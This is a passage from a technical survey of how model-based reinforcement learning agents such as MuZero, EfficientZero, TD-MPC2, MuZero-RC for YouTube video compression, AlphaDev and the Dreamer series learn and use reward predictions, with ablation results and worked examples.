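The errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Predictions were worse for less likely sequences. They also tested how well the model from one stage of training could evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model did best on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test there covered only five steps.

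These errors limit what planning can find. In another experiment, He and colleagues removed the learned action probabilities that normally guide the search, so that it explored all actions evenly. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model. This search worked well in Cart Pole when it used the true environment as its model. With MuZero's model, it did much worse there and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the learned probabilities helped, both by saving time and by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the predicted rewards were more accurate.

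MuZero thus has some protection against model exploitation, because its search gives few visits to plans it has rarely tried, whether or not they are good. This bias also makes a new reward harder to introduce. Someone who changes the objective usually wants different behaviour, and the model is least accurate about behaviour that differs from what the agent has been doing.

He et al. studied three fairly small, deterministic environments, and they warn against extending the results to agents with additional training signals. For MuZero, the results strongly suggest that training a model for value equivalence is not enough to make it value equivalent.

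### Most of the benefit of planning comes during training

MuZero plays well despite this limited model. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off parts of its search on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated robots. MuZero can use search to produce training targets and to choose actions, both while it gathers data and in the final test. The table gives the median score, on a scale where a randomly initialised policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

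| Use of deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the gain from search was therefore already in the policy network by the end of training. In a separate comparison, searching during the test added only 7.4 percentage points. The median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the baseline, which used far fewer.

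Better predictions of the next state helped only a little. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator at test time, the median gain was about 2 points. Breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly, did very badly even with the simulator, probably because the value function's estimates were poor for actions that the policy rarely took.

Search helped strongly in the test on Go and Acrobot, a swinging two-link robot, so the pattern depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero's Go play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training, while its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulations.

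Editing a trained agent's reward may therefore not be enough to redirect it. If a programmer replaced g's reward predictions with a correct new function, the search would still start from the old policy's preferences and end with the old value estimates. Where search added only a few points before the change, the agent would probably play much as it did before.

### A bias in the loss, and a repair

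*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) showed that MuZero's loss can lead to wrong value estimates when chance affects what happens next, even if the model of the environment is perfect.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. During training, the model draws one of these states at random, independently of the one in the stored game, so the two differ half the time. When they differ, the loss trains the value of an imagined good state towards the result of a real bad one, or vice versa. Both values drift towards 0.5, so the agent can no longer tell the good state from the bad one.

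*λ-models* tests whether this matters in practice by adding random noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. With a little noise, a MuZero-style agent kept its performance. At the highest noise level, it did no better than an agent whose model had been trained without any value-based loss, and worse than one trained with a rival loss called IterVAML.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) reduces the problem to a few states, with a loss that checks only predicted rewards. An agent enters room A or room C with equal probability. Pressing left in A or right in C gives a reward of 1, and the other presses give 0. A wrong model predicts that the agent always enters a room B, where either button gives ½. If the training data come from random presses, the true model has an expected squared error of ½, because it often samples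 the wrong room. The wrong model's error is only ¼, so minimizing the loss selects the wrong model. An agent that looks at the room before pressing can get a reward of 1 every time, but the wrong model predicts a reward of ½ for that policy.

Jiang's other example has no randomness. In the real environment, a game that ends with a press of the right button gives no reward. A wrong model matches the real rewards except that it predicts a reward of 100 for pressing right at every step. In a game of 20 steps, random play produces that sequence about once in a million games, so the reward data will almost never reveal the mistake. A planner searching for the highest return would find the sequence immediately. A loss that checked the predicted states would need far less data to rule out the wrong model.

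Two years after *λ-models*, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the original criticism and proposed a fix. The bias arises when the model is random, whether or not the environment is. MuZero's g is deterministic, so it can move to a single hidden state with a value of 0.5, the correct average, instead of drawing a good or bad state. Under some continuity conditions, a suitable deterministic model always exists for one-step value prediction, though training may not find it.

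For random models, the loss can be fixed by removing the penalty for randomness. The expected loss equals the error one wants to reduce plus the variance of the model's predicted values. A program can estimate that variance by drawing several samples from the model, then subtract it. In Jiang's example with the rooms, this would lower the true model's error from ½ to ¼ and leave the wrong model's at ¼. The true model would no longer score worse, but random presses still couldn't show which model was right.

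The correction can't repair the values of individual states, so Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues recommend using it to train the model and a standard loss to train the value function. They tested the corrected loss on seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style agent on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. The random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator was deterministic, possibly because randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

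### EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 add a different training signal

A reward is a single number, and in many games it is nearly always zero. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, concluded that reward, value and policy together don't provide enough information to train a good model from little experience. Their agent, EfficientZero, keeps MuZero's structure but adds a consistency loss. After g predicts the next hidden state, h encodes the frame that actually came next, and training pulls the prediction towards that encoding, which a stop-gradient holds fixed. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step, all derived from the screen rather than the score.

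EfficientZero also changes what the reward predictor predicts. In Pong, it is easy to foresee that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame in which the point will be lost. A predictor that is one frame off gets two frames wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network to predict the value prefix, the discounted sum of rewards so far along an imagined path, because being one frame off hardly changes that sum. A third change uses the current model to update value targets from old games.

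After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% of human performance on a standard set of Atari games. It was the first agent to beat the human average with so little data. The consistency loss may matter most when data are scarce. Hamrick and colleagues, who trained MuZero for much longer, found that training it to reconstruct observations as well made its model slightly more accurate but didn't change its behavior much.

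EfficientZero's main change to MuZero is that its world model learns partly from what the next frame looks like, although reward errors still shape it too. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) overlooks this change and groups EfficientZero with MuZero as a model supervised only by reward and policy.

TD-MPC2 takes the same approach to robot control. The original TD-MPC, from *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), had already combined reward and value prediction with prediction of the next latent state. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) give latent prediction a weight of 20 in the loss, and reward and value prediction 0.1 each. These weights don't directly measure how much each prediction influences training, because the errors are on different scales. The reward predictor is a separate network with 631,397 parameters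 in the standard version, but its errors also train the encoder and the dynamics through the latent state, since no stop-gradient blocks them.

TD-MPC2 chooses actions by searching much as PETS does, with 512 action sequences of three steps each, but it scores them with predicted rewards and a learned value for everything afterwards. Hansen and colleagues used the same settings for 104 control tasks, and TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods in every group of tasks.

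In TD-MPC2, a single agent with 317 million weights was also trained on 80 tasks. A vector identifies the current task and is an input to all five of the agent's networks, including the encoder and the dynamics network, so even the prediction of how a body moves can depend on the goal. The learned vectors were more similar for tasks with similar bodies and objects than for tasks with similar goals.

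Hansen and colleagues tested what happens when the goal changes. They trained an agent on 70 tasks and then adapted it to ten new ones. In one of these, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards, and the agent started from the task vector for running backwards. The cheetah's body and the physics were the same and only the reward was different, but they still retrained the whole model on new experience instead of just replacing the reward. After 20,000 steps, the pretrained agents scored about twice as high across the ten tasks as agents trained from scratch, so much of the model carried over.

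Later work has kept this arrangement. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) builds on TD-MPC2 and describes the same joint training of encoder, dynamics, reward and value. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero's dynamics function as predicting the next latent state and the reward together. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style models in linear control problems, where mathematical guarantees are possible. It treats predicting costs (negative rewards), values and actions as a defining feature of the method.

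### The five questions for MuZero and its successors

| Question | MuZero on Atari | MuZero in board games | EfficientZero | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | People: the game's score | People: the game's result | People: the game's score | People: a rule for each task |
| What scores imagined steps? | Predicted rewards and values | Predicted values | Predicted sums of rewards, and values | Three predicted rewards and a value |
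| Do reward errors train the shared model? | Yes | There is no reward error, but value errors do | Yes, along with a consistency loss | Yes, along with latent prediction |
| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | No | No | No | No |
| Does the reward stay fixed? | The score does, the predictor does not | The result does, the value does not | The score does, the predictor does not | The rule does, the predictor does not |

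In all four columns, people wrote a fixed reward, and the agent plans with its own predictions. Freezing the weights after training would stop the predictors from changing, but any errors in them would remain.

TD-MPC2 looks like the easiest of these agents to convert to a hand-written reward, because its reward predictor is a separate network and many of its tasks have measured states with known meanings. Suppose a programmer trained a decoder to recover those states from the latent state, and replaced the predictor with a hand-written function. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, which is typical for TD-MPC2, the three planned steps would contribute 2.97 of a total return of 100. The other 97% would still come from a value function trained on the old reward.

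## MuZero in YouTube's video compression

Most commercial tasks, unlike games, don't come with a score. When DeepMind adapted MuZero to compress videos for YouTube, its engineers had to write a reward themselves, and a weighted sum of their two aims didn't work. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov et al., 2022) describes the agent, MuZero-RC, and its unusual reward.

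### One number per frame

A codec is a program that compresses a video for sending and decompresses it for viewing. YouTube widely uses a codec called VP9, and libvpx is the open-source implementation of VP9. For every frame, libvpx must choose a quantisation parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255. A low QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. The user sets a limit on the bitrate, and "rate control" means choosing the QPs that give the best quality within that limit.

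The choices affect one another. If a clip shows a person talking and then sport, bits spent on the talking are no longer available for the sport. The codec also builds many frames from others, so a badly encoded frame degrades the frames built from it.

In MuZero-RC, an episode is one encoding of a short clip, and each action sets the QP for one frame. libvpx first scans the whole clip and collects statistics on each frame, such as the amount of motion. The agent receives these statistics instead of the pictures, along with the quality, bits and QP of every frame encoded so far, the position and type of the next frame, the length of the clip and the bitrate limit.

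The reward arrives only after the last frame, when the encoder reports the bitrate and the quality of the result. The measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the encoded ones. Halving that error adds about 3 decibels (dB).

### Why a weighted reward failed

The obvious reward subtracts a penalty for bitrate from the quality:

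PSNR − λ × (bitrate − limit).

Suppose the weight λ is 0.005, so that 100 extra kilobits per second (kbps) carry a penalty of 0.5 dB. If those bits add 0.8 dB of quality to a clip, the agent gains by exceeding the bitrate limit, but if they add only 0.3 dB, it gains by staying well below it. Standard methods adjust λ during training, but Mandhane and colleagues argue that no single value suits every video and every limit, so each combination would need its own weight.

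They trained a MuZero agent with this kind of reward anyway, and it did very badly. At equal PSNR, its files were 256% larger than those from libvpx's own rate control. It exceeded the limit by more than 5% in about a quarter of cases and landed within 5% of the limit in only 0.68%, because it usually used far too few bits. The agent was hard to tune and the figures come from one stable version, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But a weight that is too low for some clips and too high for others would be expected to produce both overshooting and undershooting.

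### Competing with its own past

The replacement, called self-competition, needs no weight. For each pair of video and bitrate limit, a program outside the network keeps a running average of the agent's past PSNR and another of its past overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the limit. It then scores a new episode as follows:

1. If either the new encode or the past average exceeds the limit, the agent gets +1 if its new overshoot is no larger than the average, and −1 otherwise.
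2. If both are within the limit, the agent gets +1 if its new PSNR is at least the average, and −1 otherwise.

The agent therefore has to stay within the limit before quality counts. After each episode, the program updates both averages. The published pseudocode gives the latest result a weight of 0.9 and the old average a weight of 0.1, so the agent mostly competes with its previous attempt.

The table follows four invented attempts at one clip with a limit of 512 kbps.

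| Attempt | PSNR (dB) | Bitrate (kbps) | Past average PSNR | Past average overshoot | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4 | 510 | 38.00 | −2.0 | +1 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 511 | 38.36 | −2.0 | −1 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 532 | 38.22 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 38.2 | 511 | 38.47 | 17.9 | +1 |

Attempt 1 beats the original average quality of 38.00 and raises it to 38.36. Attempt 2 would have beaten the original average but loses to the new one. Attempt 3 has the best picture quality but loses because it exceeds the bitrate limit. It also pushes the average overshoot above zero, so attempt 4 wins just by staying within the limit. Attempt 4 therefore scores +1, while attempt 2 scored −1 with the same quality and bitrate.

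The reward is computed entirely outside the network, by a fixed rule in short, readable code. The score for a particular encode still changes, because it depends on averages of the agent's past results, and the standard rises as the agent improves. Mandhane and colleagues count these averages as part of the state when they relate their rule to older methods, which makes the reward a fixed function again. But the agent's observations don't include the averages, so the same observations and encode can earn different rewards over training.

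Because the target moves, MuZero-RC's value function estimates how likely the agent is to beat its own past performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, regardless of how good the clip looks.

Self-competition takes a lot of computation because the agent must encode each pair of clip and limit several times before the averages become a useful standard. The training set had 20,000 clips and five limits, or 100,000 pairs, and the agent encoded 400 million frames in all. At roughly 150 frames a clip, that is about 27 attempts per pair. For larger collections, Mandhane and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the standard for videos the agent has not yet encoded, which would put learned weights inside the reward rule.

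### What the model learns besides winning

Like MuZero in board games, MuZero-RC has no reward predictor. Its value network learns to predict the final +1 or −1, and that prediction guides the 200 simulations the agent runs for each QP it chooses during training.

The network also learns to predict the PSNR and number of bits of the last encoded frame, and the expected PSNR and bitrate of the whole video. Mandhane and colleagues found these predictions crucial for learning how encoding works. A win or loss at the end of a clip apparently carries too little information to train a good model. Ye and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about rewards in Atari games.

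The last two measurements are what a hand-written reward for this task would need, so a programmer could, in principle, ignore the value network and score each imagined encode by its predicted quality and bitrate. Nobody tried this in the paper, and the predictions would be least reliable for a new objective that called for different QPs, because the whole-video predictions are trained on episodes in which the agent chose the remaining QPs in its usual way.

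### Smaller files, and a limit mostly kept

Mandhane and colleagues tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips from a public set of YouTube videos, all at 480p, a fairly low resolution. They encoded each clip at nine bitrate limits between 256 and 768 kbps, both with the agent and with libvpx's own rate control, which gave a curve of quality against bitrate for each method. The saving at equal quality is the average gap in bitrate between the two curves over the range of quality they share.

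The headline figure of 6.28% comes from a variant called Augmented MuZero-RC. When this variant compares an encode with past results, it replaces PSNR with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot, so the agent can also win by saving bits. This brings back a weighted sum, but only to decide between encodes that already respect the limit.

| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in size at equal PSNR | – | −4.72% | −6.28% |
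| Change in size at equal SSIM | – | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Change in size at equal VMAF | – | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Encodes over the limit | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Encodes over by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Encodes within 5% of the limit | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

A five-second clip at 512 kbps takes 320 kilobytes, so a saving of 6.28% is about 20 kilobytes. Both agents exceeded the limit far less often than libvpx did, though the augmented agent still exceeded it in about one encode in six.

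The agent did not train on SSIM or VMAF, two measures meant to track what viewers perceive. The saving is smaller on both, and on VMAF it is less than a third of the headline figure. So a good part of the gain is specific to the measure the engineers chose to reward.

The agent did no planning in these tests because search would have taken too long. Instead, it used the QP to which its policy, trained on the results of earlier searches, gave the highest probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies MuZero-RC as the one deployed system in its chapter that plans with a learned model instead of reacting from a policy or value alone, but that describes the training, not the agent that produced the 6.28%.

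The policy had nonetheless learned to look ahead, in a sense. In one clip with a scene change near the end, libvpx ran out of bits and encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved some bits from the first 140 frames.

### On YouTube

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) announced that the agent was in production on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic" and had cut bitrate by an average of 4% across a large, varied set of videos. Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022), published the same day, reported a broader claim by Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, that most but not all YouTube videos used MuZero. DeepMind didn't explain in the announcement how it measured the 4%, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 6.28% from the controlled test.

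Another of the researchers, Chenjie Gu, told Kahn that on slideshows the agent often allocated too many bits to the transitions and too few to the slides, which are what people look at. Gu attributed this to the agent not understanding how humans experience video. The reward may also be partly responsible, since PSNR treats a pixel error in a transition like any other. But slides fill most of a slideshow's frames, so blurring them should lower the PSNR too, and the policy may just have been bad at an unusual kind of video. Although YouTube's engineers could read and edit the reward function, they fixed the problem with hard-coded rules for slideshows that bypassed the agent.

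There is less evidence about later use. DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reported that MuZero had also begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references. The post reported further savings but did not quantify them. DeepMind's undated page *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes the YouTube work in the present tense. The public libvpx code hosted by Chromium has an interface that lets an external model set each frame's QP, and AOMedia's encoder for AV1, a newer codec, has a similar one. MuZero could use such an interface, but so could any other controller. Some version of MuZero is therefore probably still running at YouTube.

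The MuZero agent's importance may be shrinking. According to *YouTube’s next big upgrade could make videos use 30% less data* (Mirchandani, 2026), YouTube plans to introduce AV2 early in 2027, with compression about 30% better than AV1's. An agent trained on VP9 would need retraining to control a different codec.

### AlphaDev: correctness tested, speed mostly predicted

DeepMind also applied AlphaZero to the short sorting routines that larger programs call constantly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an agent that writes a routine one processor instruction at a time. Its reward has two parts, correctness and latency, which is the time a routine takes to run. To score correctness, a program runs the routine on test inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. The latency reward is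 based on either a penalty for each added instruction or the actual running time measured on several machines.

The length penalty works only when shorter routines are faster. Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and latency in routines for a fixed number of items. For routines that accept up to five items, the correlation was −0.68, so longer routines tended to be faster. The penalty would have tended to favor slower routines there, so the engineers switched to measured latency.

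Measuring latency is slow, however, so AlphaDev never does it during its search. It has one value network for correctness and another for latency, and the search uses the second to estimate speed. AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. For sorts of six to eight items, the team also replaced the exact simulation with MuZero's learned model, mainly to make the agent faster.

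A wrong latency estimate does limited harm in AlphaDev because it produces a finished routine that people can test before using. Reviewers tested the routines for sorting three, four and five items before they entered a standard C++ library. By contrast, MuZero-RC itself is deployed, and it makes new choices for every video it encodes.

### The five questions for the compression agent

| Question | MuZero-RC |
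|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | People: a rule that compares quality and bitrate with the agent's past results |
| What scores imagined steps? | A learned value during training; in the tests there were no imagined steps |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | There is no reward error, but value errors do, along with errors in four predicted measurements |
| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | No |
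| Does the reward stay fixed? | The rule does, but the score it gives the same encode does not |

Mandhane and colleagues suggest that future versions could maximise VMAF instead of PSNR, or produce the smallest file above a given quality. Either objective would need only a small edit to the rule, but the agent would then have to learn again from new encodes. Training took 15 hours and 3,000 processor cores the first time.

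## Dreamer 1 to 3 learn reward as part of the world model

Dreamer 1, 2 and 3 all have a reward head inside the world model. Its errors train the shared weights, and it predicts the reward for every step the agent imagines. The rest of the world model is trained mainly to reproduce the camera image, which contains no reward. That looks like a better starting point for keeping reward separate from the world model than MuZero's loss, which covers only rewards, values and moves.

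*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which learned to control simulated robots from images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a prepared series of easier tasks. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), presents a revised agent and covers more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

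### One latent state, three heads

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state has two parts: h, which carries memory from step to step, and z, which describes the current moment. At each step, the model does three things:

1. The sequence model computes a new h from the previous h, the previous z and the last action.
2. The encoder combines h with the new image to produce z.
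3. The dynamics predictor guesses z from h alone, without the image.

The dynamics predictor makes imagination possible because the model can continue with the guessed z when there is no image. Both versions of z are random samples. In DreamerV2, z consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values.

Three heads take h and z as input. The decoder reproduces the image, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on or ends. Their errors add up to DreamerV3's prediction loss,

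−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z),

where x is the real image, r is the reward the environment paid, and c is 1 if the episode continued and 0 if it ended. Each term is large when a head gave a low probability to what actually happened. Two further terms pull the encoder's z and the dynamics predictor's guess towards each other. Each has a stop-gradient on one side, which lets the engineers train the guess harder than they train the encoder.

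As in MuZero, errors in the predicted reward also change the weights that encode the image and predict the next state. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer also has to predict the image itself, and a 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, compared with one for the reward.

### From predicted rewards to a policy

People wrote the reward for Minecraft. The agent gets +1 the first time in each episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, as well as +0.01 for each heart of health it regains and -0.01 for each heart it loses. Hafner and colleagues also had to fix the environment, which originally ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before the diamond reached its inventory. Many successful episodes therefore went unrewarded. They also show the agent the largest number of each item it has held so far. Without this, a reward head could hardly predict whether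 another log would earn a point.

None of these rewards goes directly to the actor, as the Dreamer papers call the policy network. Training starts from a latent state that the encoder computed from stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and this repeats for about 15 steps. The reward head scores each state and the critic estimates its value. The program then works backwards from the last state, T, to calculate a λ-return for each one:

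Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁], with R_T = v_T.

Here r, c and v are the outputs of the reward head, the continuation head and the critic. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, so the formula depends mostly on the imagined rewards that follow and gives the critic's next estimate a weight of 5%. The table uses invented predictions for a short rollout in which the agent picks up its first log at the second state. The last column shows what happens if the reward head fails to predict the reward for the log.

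| State | Predicted reward | Critic's value | λ-return | λ-return with the log missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.95 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.98 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 4 | – | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The critic learns to predict these returns, so its estimate for the first state would rise from 2.4 towards 2.95, or fall towards 2.00 if the head missed the log. The actor learns to increase the returns, with a small bonus for varied choices. If the head never predicts a reward for logs, the actor won't learn to collect them from imagined play, however often the real game rewards it for doing so.

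Dreamer 1's actor depends especially closely on the reward head. The program passes gradients back through the predicted values, rewards and states to calculate how a slight change in each action would change the return. The world model's weights stay fixed during this phase, but the reward head's gradients help determine how the actor changes. On Atari, DreamerV2 instead makes an imagined action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, but this still relies on predicted rewards. Over a full run, DreamerV2's policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, while the real game supplied 50 million inputs.

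When a Dreamer agent acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without planning. The reward head influences that action only through earlier training.

### How much the reward shapes the model

Reward errors and image errors train the same weights, so blocking either with a stop-gradient shows how much the agent's performance depends on it. Hafner and colleagues ran this test on DreamerV2 across all 55 Atari games, counting scores within 5% of each other as ties.

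| | Full agent | No reward gradients | No image gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games better / worse / tied | – | 15 / 22 / 18 | 3 / 51 / 1 |
| Median score (professional gamer = 1) | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Mean score (professional gamer = 1) | 11.33 | 6.18 | 0.31 |
| Mean score (world record = 1, capped at 1) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The agent learned almost nothing without image gradients, but did about as well as before without reward gradients. It improved on 15 games and got worse on 22, which is not far from chance. The mean score fell by almost half, but a few games with very high scores dominate that average, and removing a routine normalisation step from the network lowered it just as much. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which would explain the 15 games that improved.

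The experiment used a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 and removed only some of reward's influence on the model. The agent still chose its actions to earn reward, so reward determined which parts of each game the model was trained on, as it does in PETS.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 1's model in three ways: by reconstructing images, by a contrastive method that matches latent states to images without reconstructing them, and by predicting rewards alone. Image reconstruction worked best on most tasks, the contrastive method solved about half of them, and reward prediction alone was not enough. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues repeated the stop-gradient test on 14 varied tasks. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction, though reward and value gradients also helped on some tasks.

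The mention of value gradients suggests that the design changed. In the first description of DreamerV3, the world model, critic and actor train without sharing gradients. The later ablation blocked value gradients, so in the revised agent, errors in predicting value apparently shape the latent state too. This ties the world model slightly more closely to the objective, although the agent's performance depends little on these gradients.

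This is encouraging for separating reward from the model. An engineer could put a stop-gradient between Dreamer's reward head and the rest of the model, and the agent would probably perform almost as well on most tasks. The same change would not work for MuZero, because its model has no other training signal. Training on images doesn't seem to hurt performance either. On 57 Atari games, DreamerV3's median score was 830% of a human gamer's, compared with 693% for MuZero.

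### What reconstruction misses

An image loss weights each object by the area it covers, so a model can reproduce nearly the whole picture and still leave out the one object that matters. Hafner and colleagues suspect that DreamerV2 did badly in the Atari game Video Pinball because the ball occupies a single pixel.

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) therefore removes reconstruction from DreamerV3. It learns its latent state by predicting rewards, continuation and values, much as MuZero does, and by predicting which action led from one state to the next. It keeps a decoder to show what the latent state contains, but with a stop-gradient in front of it.

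On 20 simulated control tasks, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 739.6 for DreamerV3. The revised DreamerV3 has since closed that gap, and its individual scores on the same tasks average 786 (the table that reports them labels this figure as the median). The two kinds of training therefore work about equally well on ordinary backgrounds.

Burchi and Timofte then replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of cars driving. Their reimplementation of DreamerV3 fell to 83.6, not far above the 47.9 that random actions score, while MuDreamer scored 517.0. On a task that requires catching a ball in a cup, DreamerV3 scored 27.9 and MuDreamer 904.5. The decoded images showed that DreamerV3 did worse because it reproduced details of the traffic and lost the robot's body, while MuDreamer's latent state kept the body and blurred the traffic.

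A model shaped by reward can ignore distractions, but this has two drawbacks. Like MuZero, it has difficulty with new objectives, since the blurred traffic would be of little use for a reward that depended on the cars. It also depends on frequent rewards. In the version of the cart-pole task where rewards are rare, MuDreamer scored 582.0 on a plain background, compared with 792.9 for DreamerV3. With the videos, MuDreamer scored 0.

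MuDreamer also relies on more than the reward. Its average score on plain backgrounds dropped to 628.8 without the value predictor, 648.0 without the action predictor, and 505.4 without both. The action predictor is unrelated to the objective, so even MuDreamer's model is shaped partly by something independent of reward.

### How the reward head fails

The first failure occurs before the agent has learned anything. DreamerV3's reward head and critic spread their predictions over a wide range of values, so with random initial weights they can predict large rewards that don't exist. The actor then pursues these rewards, which delays learning. This is a pure case of model exploitation, since the predicted rewards have no basis in experience. Hafner and colleagues fixed it by initializing the output weights of both networks to zero, so that every state starts with a predicted reward and value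 of zero.

A harder problem is that the reward head can learn to miss real rewards. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the true ones in four environments where large rewards are rare. One was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, where the head missed most of the rare rewards.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of timing problem that Ye and colleagues found in Pong. A reward prediction that is one frame off counts as two errors, while always predicting zero counts as only one, so a reward head that can't identify the exact step does better by predicting zero. The image often doesn't show the exact step, for example when a robot pushes a block into a bin and the reward comes at the first contact.

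These errors affected the agents' behaviour. In a task with a simulated desk, the head failed to detect the second of three jobs, and the agent got stuck after the first. In an earthmoving task, the head missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped them beside the truck. In both cases, people had written a reasonable reward, and the environment had returned it correctly.

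Making the reward network larger or changing the loss function barely helped. Training the network on more examples of rare rewards helped somewhat. DreamSmooth instead smooths the rewards over time before training. With Gaussian smoothing, a reward of 1 at step 50 becomes a series of smaller rewards that peak at step 50 and add up to 1, so a prediction that is off by a step or two is penalized only slightly.

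In Crafter, smoothing improved reward prediction in 15 of the 19 subtasks that the agents ever completed. The comparison favours smoothing, however, because a prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half of the target at the right step. For the original reward, the prediction had to exceed 0.5. The Gaussian that Lee and colleagues used for smoothing peaks at about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 was enough.

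Gaussian smoothing clearly improved the agent's scores on the desk task, the earthmoving task and a task with a robot hand, but lowered them in Crafter. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives were the cause. Gaussian smoothing spreads part of each reward over earlier steps, so the reward head must predict rewards that the agent has yet to earn. In Crafter, which has many rewards, the head began to predict some that never came. A variant that spreads each reward only over later steps produced fewer false positives and did better there. They also proved that this kind of smoothing leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent can remember its past states.

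Smoothing also means that people no longer directly set the rewards the agent learns from. They still write the original rule, but the agent trains only on the smoothed rewards. Someone who read the rule would not see the values used to train the reward head.

As a different safeguard, the revised DreamerV3 trains its critic on stored experience with the environment's actual rewards as well as on imagined rollouts. The stored experience has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined rollouts. If the reward head fails to predict the points for dumping rocks, the critic can still learn that a loaded shovel above the truck is a valuable position. True rewards can therefore also influence the actor through the critic, though only as a learned estimate. DreamSmooth tested the 2023 version, which lacked this safeguard, so the failures may be less severe in the current agent.

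### Training the head on imagined states

The reward head can also be wrong about the states the actor learns from, even if it is accurate on the states it was trained on. It learns to predict rewards from latent states that the encoder has just updated with a real image. The actor learns from imagined states, which the dynamics predictor predicts up to 15 steps after the last image.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, address this in a method they published in November 2026 and built on DreamerV3. They take a moment from stored experience and let the model run forward for 15 steps, using the actions the agent really took but no further images. Since the environment paid real rewards during those steps, they can compare each predicted reward with the true one. They call this an open-loop loss:

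average over h = 1 … 15 of ℓ(rₜ₊ₕ, q(sg[z̃ₕ, uₕ])).

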